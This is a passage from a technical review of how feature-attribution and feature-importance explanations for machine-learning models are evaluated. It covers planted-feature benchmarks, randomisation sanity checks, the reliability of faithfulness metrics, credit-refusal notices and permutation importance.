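1. Keep each image's original label with probability r, and otherwise switch it to the other class.
2. Add a mark, such as a watermark, according to the new label.
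3. Train a model and check its accuracy on new images.

A model that ignores the mark has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r = 0.5, the labels are random with respect to the original picture, so only the mark predicts them. Even with only 20 test images, a model that ignored the mark would get 19 or more right only about once in 50,000 attempts, and Zhou and colleagues used about 200 per pair of classes. Any model with 95% accuracy is therefore using the mark.

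The method still works when r is larger, but it gives only a bound on how much credit each feature should get. Suppose r = 0.8 and the model is nearly perfect. Accuracy is 50% with no information, at most 80% with the original picture alone, and 100% with the mark alone. Averaged over the two orders in which the picture and the mark can be added, the mark adds at least (50 + 20)/2 = 35 percentage points and the picture at most (30 + 0)/2 = 15. The mark should therefore get at least 70% of the credit.

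A model can also use the absence of a mark. If only positive images have a watermark, the model can classify an image as negative because the watermark's usual place is empty. An attribution that highlights the empty place is then correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution anywhere a mark could have appeared.

They trained 100 networks to tell apart pairs of similar bird species with r = 0.5 and one of five marks: a watermark, blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe of altered colour or a stripe of noise. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and for those networks nearly all the attribution should have fallen in the marked region. None of the five attribution methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a uniform map. It did well on watermarks and worse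 on other marks. The methods also tended to identify a watermark's presence better than its absence.

The result was more extreme in a test on text, where Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network labelled over 97% of reviews correctly, which was possible only by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of its attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Models that first select a set of words and then classify from those words alone did much better, and nearly all of them selected the articles almost perfectly. But when half of each review had uninformative articles, these models often selected some of those too.

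Pixels outside the marked region could help a model classify the relabelled data, although Zhou and colleagues maintain that nothing there can contribute to high accuracy. For example, a network could detect a dimmed centre by comparing it with the brightness of the edges. The edges alone carry no information about the label, but they help the network interpret the centre, as a suppressor variable helps by cancelling noise in another feature. Some of the attribution that the test counts as wrong may therefore be right, though this argument is less convincing when an explanation misses a watermark.

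### Randomising the weights or the labels

Some checks don't require knowing the correct attribution. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, reasons that because everything a network has learned is in its weights, an explanation should change when random numbers replace them. For the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do. The test randomises a trained network's weights all at once, layer by layer until all are random, or in a single layer with the others intact, and compares the heat maps before and after.

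In a second test, the researcher trains one network on correct labels and another on randomly shuffled ones, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes. The second network can only memorise its labels, so its maps should differ from those of the first, which learned what a dog looks like. Researchers measure the similarity by comparing the maps' pixel rankings or visual structure.

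Guided backpropagation failed these tests, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. Both had done well on other measures, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). A map that stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned can't help anyone debug that network.

Passing the test proves much less, because the test can detect an explanation that doesn't depend on the model, but not one that depends on it in the wrong way. Suppose a method explains the linear function by reporting 1/w₁ and 1/w₂. With weights of 4 and 1, it reports 0.25 and 1, which puts the features in the wrong order. It still passes, because the reported values change whenever the weights change.

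Failing a test is not always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the data. When an image contains a single object, a map from a trained network and one from a random network may both highlight that object. The study therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and separate networks trained to name each. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from the random network's, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient.

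Arras and colleagues go further and suspect that randomisation tests are too far removed from the actual prediction to make fine comparisons between methods. Their own ranking is almost the reverse of the one those tests give, with guided backpropagation near the top and Grad-CAM at the bottom. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a map may highlight the right object without changing when the final layers, which combine the evidence into an answer, are damaged. The 2020 debugging tests found that methods that modify how signals travel back through the network were insensitive to changes in the higher layers.

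The debugging tests use planted faults instead of planted features. Adebayo sorted the faults by whether they come from the training data, the model or the test-time inputs. Attribution methods could reveal a spurious background, subject to the doubt about that dataset, but could not conclusively identify mislabeled training images. Participants in the study failed to spot defective models from the attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

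### From planted features to natural ones

A method that finds a watermark may still miss whatever a model uses in ordinary photographs. People who build these benchmarks generally concede this. Liu and colleagues say there is almost certainly a gap between artificial and real data, and *AttributionLab* (2023) acknowledges that its fully synthetic setting may look primitive. Both accept this limitation in exchange for control.

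Liu and colleagues tried to make artificial data more realistic by imitating real tables. For the wine data, they copied the pairwise correlations among 11 measurements and labelled the artificial wines according to the most similar real ones. However, their method draws every feature from a normal distribution, which real measurements may not follow.

Yang and Kim reply that a planted feature is the easier test, so a method that fails it will probably fail harder ones. That is reasonable if the test is easier in every respect. But Grad-CAM has trouble with small rendered shapes for a reason that has little to do with large objects in photographs, so it may fail on the shapes and still work on the objects. Success on a planted feature is an even less reliable guide to other cases than failure. SHAP's results varied from one planted mark to another within the same set of bird photographs.

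The artefacts that matter most in practice are ones nobody planted. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) found that attribution methods can often confirm a spurious signal that the researcher already suspects, but seem to be poor at revealing an unexpected one. A researcher may dismiss a bright corner of a heat map as noise unless they already know about the watermark there.

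Zhou and colleagues conclude that before explaining a real model, developers should train a similar one that must use a known feature and check whether the planned method highlights that feature. This test can rule out a bad method for a particular task with little effort. It gives no direct evidence about any one heat map of the real model, because that model learned from different data.

### Regions marked by people

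Medical images often come with an expert's outline of the tumour. Like an annotator's box around a car, the outline isn't ground truth for an explanation, because it doesn't show what the classifier used. Arras and colleagues cite real classifiers that rely on the background. These classifiers fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and they detect a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations that overlap better with tumours are also more faithful. They trained two versions of a ResNet-50 to identify the type of tumour, using 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients on which radiologists had outlined the tumours. One version was trained normally, and the other with an extra objective that encouraged the Grad-CAM map of a flipped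 or cropped image to match the flipped or cropped map of the original. Neither version was given the outlines during training.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Maps whose brightest pixel is in the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the map inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
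| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved toward the tumours, but scores improved on one of the three removal tests, got worse on another and stayed the same on the third. Akter and colleagues conclude that researchers should report localisation and faithfulness separately. There was reason to expect the two to differ on this dataset, because earlier work had found that the type of tumour can be predicted without using the tumour, partly from the position of the chosen slice. For pituitary tumours, the ordinary model was right 94.87% of the time, yet the brightest pixel in its map fell inside the tumour in only 7.13% of cases.

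The evidence is modest because the study used one dataset, one attribution method and one random seed, and its authors don't claim statistical significance. The higher overlap with tumours came without a consistent gain on the removal tests, but the two columns describe different networks, so the scores can't show that faithfulness stayed the same. To find out whether either network relied on the tumour, a researcher could relabel the scans so that only a planted tumour predicted the label, but a network trained on those labels would no longer have learned from real patients.

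## The view that the right test depends on the explanation's use

Planted features settle which feature matters by making the others useless. Most models use several features in combination, and two removal tests can then disagree even when the experimenter knows the model completely. Suppose a bank gives an applicant 0.8 for having a steady salary (x₁) or a guarantor (x₂), and adds 0.2 for a clean repayment record (x₃):

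f(x) = 0.2·x₃ + 0.8·(x₁ OR x₂)

An applicant has all three and scores 1. Removing a field sets it to 0, which on this form simply means "no".

| Explanation | Score without these fields | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with only these fields | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x₃} | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| {x₁} | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| {x₁, x₂} | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
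| {x₁, x₃} | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

Of the two single-field explanations, the repayment record does better on comprehensiveness and the salary does better on sufficiency. The measures still disagree when an explanation can include two fields, because {x₁, x₂} does best on comprehensiveness and {x₁, x₃} does best on sufficiency. An applicant who asks which one thing would lower her score the most if she lost it should be told it is her repayment record. If she asks which one thing would have produced most of the score by itself, the answer is her salary, or equally her guarantor.

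Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity also conflicts with both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They construct a four-feature model whose score of 20 never rises when a feature is removed, and compare three attributions for it. The first has the best infidelity (0, against 25.5 and 28), the second the best sufficiency (13, against 14 and 19) and the third the best comprehensiveness (19, against 15 and 14). They argue that "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model, so no single metric can be correct for every use.

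### The reliability studies

With real networks, this kind of disagreement is hard to tell from noise. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed statistics that psychologists use to check whether a test gives consistent results. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and scored five kinds of heat map on all 10,000 test images. Four came from attribution methods and the fifth from an edge detector that ignores the network. They scored the maps with AOPC, removing either the most or the least relevant pixels first, and with a measure from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola that removes one pixel at a time and correlates the drops in output with the attributions.

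If one attribution method is better than another, a metric should usually rank it higher whatever the image. Krippendorff's alpha measures this consistency:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means the ranking is the same on every image, and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first and replaced by the average colour. Replacing them with random colours instead lowered the value to 0.22. The one-pixel measure never exceeded 0.18.

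An accurate metric can still have a low alpha. One method may explain images of frogs better and another images of ships, and an accurate metric would then rank the methods differently from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues found that the scores varied with the class of image. Whatever the cause of the low alpha, a method's average score over a dataset is little help in choosing which heat map to trust for the next image.

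The two removal orders also gave roughly opposite rankings. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the best method was SHAP or the gradient multiplied by the input, depending on what replaced the pixels. When the least relevant were removed first, edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) did best. Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, edge maps give low relevance to large blocks of colour, and painting those the average colour removes little information that the network uses. Second, SHAP gives negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class, and the test removed those first, as the least relevant. "Least relevant" could equally well mean closest to zero, so part of the conflict comes from how the term is defined.

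Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network, and they use the results to illustrate that metrics can be unreliable. Later papers have built on their checks. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses correlations between metrics to find which measure different things and which are redundant. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) keeps Krippendorff's alpha and proposes changes to the model's training that should raise it.

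*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposed another standard, diagnosticity, the probability that a metric gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. Nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, so the test compares real explanations with random ones. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two measures that disagree in the bank example, did best, according to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023). Telling a real explanation from a random one is an easy test, and two metrics can both pass it while ranking the real ones differently.

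Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, introduced MetaQuantus, a program that tests metrics by changing the image or the network's weights. When the changes are too small to alter the predicted class, it checks that the metric's scores and rankings stay about the same. When they are large enough to alter the class, it checks that the scores get worse. It combines the results into a single number between 0 and 1. On ImageNet, pixel flipping scored 0.698 and faithfulness correlation 0.480, and none of the ten metrics came near 1. Some of that shortfall comes from the scale itself, because one of its four components is an average p-value, which would be about 0.5 for a metric whose scores moved only at random.

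The component scores for faithfulness correlation look worse than the total. In the ImageNet experiment, which compared three attribution methods, each method kept its rank after a small change about 33% of the time under faithfulness correlation, as expected from random ranking, and about 71% of the time under pixel flipping. A large change worsened the faithfulness correlation in only about half the cases. The metric relies on randomly drawn subsets of pixels, so more draws might make its results more stable. The three methods may also have been too similar to rank.

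Explanations written in sentences have the same problem. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two faithfulness metrics gave opposite results on an average of 48% of test cases across four language models. The test cases came from ECQA, a dataset of commonsense questions.

Hedström and colleagues point out that, without ground truth, researchers can test a metric's reliability but not its validity, meaning whether it measures what it is supposed to. A perfectly consistent metric could still measure the wrong thing for a given purpose.

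### What a highlight claims

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete". Their main evidence comes from text classifiers like those in the beer-review test, where a selector highlights some words and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers usually count the highlight as faithful because the predictor provably had no other input.

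Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews. On that basis it classifies this review as negative, then passes the predictor the word "disappointed", which seems a more plausible reason for the label. The predictor outputs "negative". The highlight is faithful by the usual definition, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have changed the decision.

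The selector could also signal its decision through the position of the highlight, much as the position of removed pixels can reveal the class in ROAR. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on IMDb film reviews, giving it only which positions were highlighted and not the words. It matched one model's decisions 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor used the signal.

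"Aligning Faithful Interpretations with Their Social Attribution" lists eight claims that someone might read into a highlight. For example, the highlighted words may support the decision, be enough to reach it, or include everything that informed it. Most of the plausible claims treat the highlight either as a summary chosen before the decision or as evidence chosen afterwards to support it. A model can satisfy one of these readings while violating the other. Which reading matters depends on whether the user wants to dispute a decision, debug the model or take its advice.

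Their design guarantees the second reading. The predictor decides from the full text, the selector then picks some words, and a final step checks that the predictor reaches the same decision from those words alone. This is a sufficiency test with a threshold. If the bank approves any score above 0.5, "salary" passes the test as evidence for the loan and "clean repayment record" fails. Passing doesn't make the salary the only basis for the decision, and their design doesn't imply that it does.

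But the Iran example can be explained more simply. The usual definition covers only the predictor, although the selector is also part of the model. A removal test on the whole classifier would reveal the problem with the highlight, because replacing "Iran" changes the output. The bank example is better evidence that the requirement is incomplete, because its tests cover the whole model and both single-field explanations are true under one reading.

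Linking faithfulness to users' expectations also carries a risk. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that people's habit of reading intentions into a model can make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg reject plausibility as a goal and want developers to work out how users will interpret an explanation, then build the model so that this interpretation is true.

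### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues use their common form for fixed-model tests to find the claim behind each metric. The form's three parts are the comparisons (the altered inputs), the assessment (which responses count in the explanation's favour) and the aggregation (how the results are combined).

For the explanation {x₃}, comprehensiveness compares the original application with (1, 1, 0), and a larger fall in score is better. Sufficiency compares it with (0, 0, 1), and a higher remaining score is better. AOPC also treats larger falls as better, but it averages them over several numbers of removed features, which can reverse a result. Removing the repayment record first, then the salary and the guarantor, gives falls of 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 1 after zero, one, two and three removals, for an AOPC of 0.35. Removing the salary, the guarantor and then the record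 gives falls of 0, 0, 0.8 and 1, for an AOPC of 0.45. The record therefore scores higher than the salary on comprehensiveness (0.2 against 0), but the order that starts with the record has the lower AOPC.

Shanklin and colleagues express eight metrics in this form and sort them into three families.

| Family | What a good explanation must do | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Give values that predict or track the changes in score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
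| Dependence | Identify features whose disturbance changes the score | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI |
| Retained support and invariance | Identify features that keep the score high alone, or leave out only features whose disturbance changes little | Sufficiency, insertion, PGU |

The prediction gap on important features (PGI) perturbs the top-ranked features, and the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) perturbs the rest. Both measure the absolute change in the output.

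The framework does not cover ROAR because ROAR also changes the model. Describing it would require at least one more choice, namely how to train the new models.

Shanklin and colleagues use a distinction from social science to explain the disagreement. People may have rival concepts of faithfulness, share a concept but specify it differently for different purposes, or agree exactly on what to measure but use instruments that make different errors. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement between these metrics to specification. Their framework reproduces each metric's ranking exactly, so the metrics define different quantities. Even if comprehensiveness and sufficiency were computed without error, they would still put {x₃} and {x₁} in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues add that accuracy requires a definite claim, which a bare list of features doesn't supply, because it could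 mean that the output depended on those features or that they were enough to produce it.

Their case against rival concepts is weaker. The framework includes only metrics that evaluate an explanation using the model's scores on particular inputs, so it is unsurprising that all eight share this standard. It leaves out concepts on which a faithful explanation must follow the network's internal computation, or an important feature must be associated with the target. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models, and they allow that choosing the replacement value may be a matter of specification in some settings and of measurement in others.

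### Reasons for refusing credit

An explanation's use can narrow the choice of test. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant will act on the listed features, so each one must change the output. The scientist can discard a few false leads but doesn't want to miss a real one.

Shanklin and colleagues test their framework on US adverse action notices. A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew guidance that had explicitly applied this requirement to complex algorithms, but the requirement remains.

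Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo published in 2022. It groups related fields into factors, such as credit history, and compares the refused applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve. Shapley values divide the difference in the log-odds of default among the factors, and the notice lists those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, among notices of a fixed length, this procedure selects the one that scores best on a variant of faithfulness correlation. The procedure therefore implies a particular test of faithfulness, and they ask whether the legal setting justifies two of its choices.

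A feature's importance depends partly on the reference profile used for comparison. Suppose the log-odds of default fall by 0.05 for each $1,000 of income and rise by 0.5 for each late payment, and a refused applicant earns $30,000 and has three late payments. Compared with someone who only just qualifies, earning $35,000 with no late payments, income contributes 0.25 to the difference in log-odds and late payments contribute 1.5, so late payments are the main reason for the refusal. Compared with a strong applicant who earns $90,000 and has no late payments, income contributes 3 and becomes the main reason.

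Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval standard. A bank sends a notice to explain why it refused an application instead of approving it, and partly to show applicants where they fell short. Under the official interpretation, the bank may compare an applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score, but it may also use the average of all applicants, so the legal support for a reference near the standard is limited. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows a reference near the standard, although their illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every field.

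The other choice, how to treat factors that act together, is still undecided. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect without the other. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, giving each interacting factor 2, so a notice that lists two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting delinquency or inquiries would. If the figure for credit use is a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

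Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case. But if either of two bad factors is enough for a penalty, the notice would omit both, as with the salary and the guarantor. The law requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons but doesn't specify how to rank factors that share an effect, and a lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a bank using Shapley values must still argue that dividing credit is the right way to decide what to disclose. They leave the procedure's assessment and aggregation for future work.

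### Poor instruments

A less charitable explanation for the disagreement is that some metrics don't work well. Shanklin and colleagues quote a comparison of metrics by Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2025), which found that some "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

Each reading explains part of the evidence. The bank example contains no noise, so better measurement can't remove the disagreement. But a difference in purpose can't explain why faithfulness correlation reordered three attribution methods almost at random after a change too small to affect the prediction, because no user needs a test that does that. Tomsett and colleagues note that a valid metric must be reliable, so a developer should check a metric's reliability on the model in question before arguing that the metric suits the intended use.

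The edge detector's success is harder to classify. Removing the least relevant pixels first tests whether a classifier can do without them. An edge map could identify such pixels correctly, since flat areas of colour often carry little information, even though it is computed without using the network. A developer who wants to know which pixels are dispensable might accept this result, but one who wants to find out whether the network has learned to rely on a watermark needs a test on which an edge detector can't do well.

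### Choosing a flattering test

Letting developers choose a test based on the explanation's use also lets them choose the test that gives the result they want. Someone selling a method that outputs {x₁} can report sufficiency, a competitor whose method outputs {x₃} can report comprehensiveness, and each can describe a use that fits the chosen test. In the credit example, a lender that doesn't want applicants to check its record of late payments could choose the strong reference profile and tell them their income was too low. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work warning that ambiguity lets providers pick explanations that are hard to contest.

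They recommend publishing the test's specification along with its justification. Sarpong and Commey likewise propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. Tomsett and colleagues advise using several metrics and studying how a method might get a misleadingly good score on each. Committing to a use and a test before seeing any scores would also help, since it is easy to write a justification afterwards.

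Only someone with access to the model can apply these measures. The applicant receives a short list of reasons and can't see which reference profile the bank chose or what reasons another would have produced. An auditor could rerun the procedure with every reference profile and every treatment of interactions that the law permits, and count how many applicants would have received different reasons. The larger that number, the more the notices depend on choices that the bank still has to defend.

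## What a fall in accuracy says about a feature and the target

Suppose removing the income field lowers the accuracy of a bank's model by five percentage points. Accuracy measures how often the model's predictions match what borrowers did, but this drop can occur even if income is not associated with repayment, and accuracy can stay the same even if it is. How to interpret either result depends largely on how the auditor removed the field.

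### Four kinds of drop

To measure the drop for a feature Xⱼ, researchers take the original accuracy and subtract the accuracy after one of four changes:

- In constant replacement, the trained model receives the same value of Xⱼ, such as the mean, in every row.
- In permutation, it receives the value of Xⱼ from another row chosen at random. The values keep their spread but lose any connection with the target Y and with the other features.
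- In conditional resampling, it receives a value drawn from cases that have the same values of the other features. The replacement keeps its connection with those features and loses only what else it indicated about Y.
- In retraining, a new model learns to predict Y without Xⱼ. ROAR is a variant that removes different pixels from each image.

The four can disagree even when the model is 100% accurate, as it is in both of these examples. In the duplicate example, Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, X₁ and X₂ both equal Y, and the model outputs X₁. In the suppressor example, Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, X₂ is a standard normal variable independent of Y, and X₁ = Y − X₂. The model outputs the sign of X₁ + X₂, which always equals Y. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

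| Test | Duplicate, removing X₁ | Duplicate, removing X₂ | Suppressor, removing X₁ | Suppressor, removing X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant replacement | 50 | 0 | 50 | 15.9 |
| Permutation | 50 | 0 | 50 | 24.0 |
| Conditional resampling | 0 | 0 | 50 | 22.5 |
| Retraining | 0 | 0 | 50 | 15.9 |

In the duplicate example, replacing X₁ with a constant or shuffling it reduces the model's accuracy to chance. Conditional resampling doesn't lower accuracy, because X₂ determines X₁ and so restores its original value. Retraining without X₁ doesn't lower accuracy either, because the new model uses X₂ instead. Removing X₂ doesn't lower accuracy on any of these tests, even though X₂ predicts Y perfectly.

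In the suppressor example, X₂ alone predicts Y no better than chance, yet removing it lowers accuracy on every test. When X₂ is set to its mean of 0, the model outputs the sign of Y − X₂, which is correct 84.1% of the time. A model retrained on X₁ alone is equally accurate. Permuting X₂ lowers accuracy further, to 76.0%, because it adds unrelated noise to the noise already in X₁.

Conditional resampling instead draws X₂ from its distribution given X₁. If X₁ is 0.5, then X₂ is either 0.5 (when Y is +1), with a probability of about 73%, or −1.5 (when Y is −1), with a probability of about 27%. The model therefore predicts each value of Y with the same probabilities, and over all values of X₁ it is right 77.5% of the time.

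### Which association each drop reveals

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) works out what a fall in accuracy implies about the data. A doctor, for example, may want to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease (an unconditional association) or which still help to predict it once the others are known (a conditional association). Either can occur without the other, so no single score can reveal both.

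Their results concern the rise in a loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions. Two examples are squared error and log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability the model gave to the true answer. An optimal model has the lowest possible average loss on the population, not just on its training data.

| Test | What a nonzero result shows | Condition | What a zero result shows | Condition |
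|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Xⱼ is associated with Y | Xⱼ is independent of the other features among cases with the same Y | Xⱼ is independent of Y | The same, and Xⱼ is also independent of the other features overall, and the model is optimal for log loss |
| Conditional resampling | Xⱼ is associated with Y given the other features | None | Xⱼ is independent of Y given the other features | The model is optimal for log loss |
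| Retraining | Xⱼ is associated with Y given the other features | Both models are optimal for squared error or log loss | Xⱼ is independent of Y given the other features | Both models are optimal for log loss |

The suppressor example does not meet the condition for permutation. Among cases with Y = +1, X₁ always equals 1 − X₂, so the two features are completely dependent. The 24-point drop therefore does not show that X₂ is associated with Y.

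Even if the features are independent overall, shuffling one can lower accuracy when that feature alone is unrelated to the target. In the earlier example, Y records whether two coin flips differ. The coins are independent, but among the cases where the results differ, one coin determines the other. Shuffling one coin's results lowers a perfect model's accuracy from 100% to 50%, although that coin alone is unrelated to Y.

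Under conditional resampling, a nonzero average change in accuracy or loss shows that Xⱼ carries information about Y that the other features don't, whatever the model. If Xⱼ added no such information, the resampled value would have the same relationship to Y and the other features as the original, so no model's average accuracy or loss would change. The practical difficulty is that the researcher must know or estimate the distribution of Xⱼ given the other features.

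Constant replacement has no comparable guarantee. Suppose a badly trained model gives some weight to a field of random numbers. Setting that field to its mean may well raise accuracy. Permuting it leaves accuracy unchanged on average, because the shuffled values are as random as the originals. This result correctly shows that the field is unrelated to the target, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores the field, since individual scores change with every shuffle.

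### What accuracy misses

A zero drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than a zero rise in log loss that a feature adds no information about the target. Suppose 90% of borrowers with a guarantor repay, compared with 60% of those without one, and the two groups are the same size. Predicting "will repay" for everyone gives the highest accuracy, 75%. A model without the guarantor field makes the same predictions, so removing the field doesn't reduce accuracy.

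Removing the field raises log loss. A model with the field gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, for an average log loss of 0.499. Without the field, the best model gives everyone 0.75, for a log loss of 0.562. Log loss changes whenever the correct probability does, even if the most likely answer, and therefore accuracy, stays the same. This matters to the bank if it sets interest rates by the probability of default.

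Tests based on squared error can also miss a feature's association with the target. In a counterexample from Ewald and colleagues, one feature sets the average of Y and another sets only how widely Y varies around that average. The best prediction under squared error is the average, so an optimal model ignores the second feature and removing it does not increase the error. The second feature is still associated with Y because it indicates how likely extreme values are.

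Log loss can overstate the effect of shuffling. The coin model assigns a probability of 1 to every answer it gives, and after a coin is shuffled, half of those answers are wrong. Log loss is infinite when the true answer is given a probability of zero, so the coin's permutation importance is infinite under log loss, while accuracy falls by only 50 points.

### Why permutation makes a model extrapolate

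Another problem is that permutation combines values that never occur together. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model with fields for sex and pregnancy. (Giles Hooker is not the Hooker who introduced ROAR.) Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The test then partly measures how the model extrapolates, as it does when an income of zero appears beside a large mortgage.

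To show the mechanism, they generated a target y equal to x₁ plus a little noise, and a second feature x₂ that had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁ but no effect on y. They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 200 such points. The data lay close to the diagonal, where both features are high or both are low. Permuting x₂ spread the test points across the whole square, including corners with no data. In an empty corner, each tree predicts the average of training points from elsewhere, which may have a similar x₁ or a similar x₂. If they have a similar x₂, the prediction changes sharply with x₂, so x₂ seems important.

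Hooker and Mentch's larger simulation had ten features with known coefficients, including five equal to 1 and one equal to 1.2. When all the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models ranked them correctly. Hooker and Mentch then gave two of the five equal features a correlation of 0.9. The forests and neural networks now ranked those two above the other three, and often above the feature with coefficient 1.2. More data removed this effect when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

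The linear models kept the correct ranking throughout. Permuting a feature in a linear model raises the expected squared error per row by 2β² times the feature's variance, where β is its coefficient, regardless of how the features are correlated. Permutation is therefore misleading when features are correlated and the model is flexible enough to make odd predictions away from its training data.

Permutation importance can correctly reflect a model's coefficients and still be a poor guide to the target. Ewald and colleagues take a target and a feature X₁ that are independent standard normal variables, let X₂ be a copy of X₁, and use the model X₁ − X₂. On the original data, this model always makes the best possible prediction, 0, with an expected squared error of 1. Permuting X₁ raises the error to 3, although neither feature carries any information about the target. In one of their simulations,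 a fitted linear model contained a similar pair of terms, 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, and permutation importance marked both irrelevant features as relevant.

The criticism is now well established. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeat it in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* and propose three replacements, including a conditional version of permutation importance. But the criticism applies mainly to claims about the target. Running the model on a shuffled row that describes a pregnant man shows exactly what the model would output for him, though that output is little evidence about who develops a disease.

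### What the alternatives measure

Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional resampling or retraining instead. In their simulations, these tests gave the same ranking, and all reduced the importance of the two correlated features. Suppose y = x₁ + x₂, where both features are normal with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. x₂ then leaves 19% of the variance in x₁ unexplained. Removing x₁ raises the squared error by 2 under permutation, 0.38 under conditional resampling and 0.19 under retraining.

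Retraining without both features raises the error by 3.8, twenty times the rise from removing either one alone, so the small individual figures don't mean that the features matter little. Hooker and Mentch consider removing features in pairs the most reliable check for this problem, though the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of features.

Bicycle rental records show the difference on real data. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly rentals with a random forest, and temperature ranked high under permutation but low when they trained a new forest after shuffling. Ewald and colleagues also got different rankings from permutation and retraining, using daily rentals. They suggest that the top features under permutation may rank high because they share information with other features. From the retraining results, they conclude that temperature and season add information that the other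 features lack. That conclusion assumes a nearly optimal model, and theirs was a forest with default settings that explained 90% of the variance in test data. Under retraining, temperature ranked higher on the daily records than on the hourly ones, presumably because a conditional drop depends on which other features the table includes and how much they overlap.

A fixed-model drop also applies to only one of many possible models. In the duplicate example, a model that outputs X₂ is as accurate as one that outputs X₁, but its permutation drop for X₁ is 0 points instead of 50. Ewald and colleagues describe methods that measure a feature's importance in every model that performs about equally well and report the range. For X₁, the range is 0 to 50 points, which shows that the data don't require a model to use X₁.

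All these results describe averages over a population, but a researcher has only a limited sample. Ewald and colleagues advise measuring drops in accuracy on data the model did not see in training, because a model can memorise random noise, which then seems important on the training data. They also recommend correcting for the number of tests, because testing many features produces some large drops by chance.

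### The statistical association property

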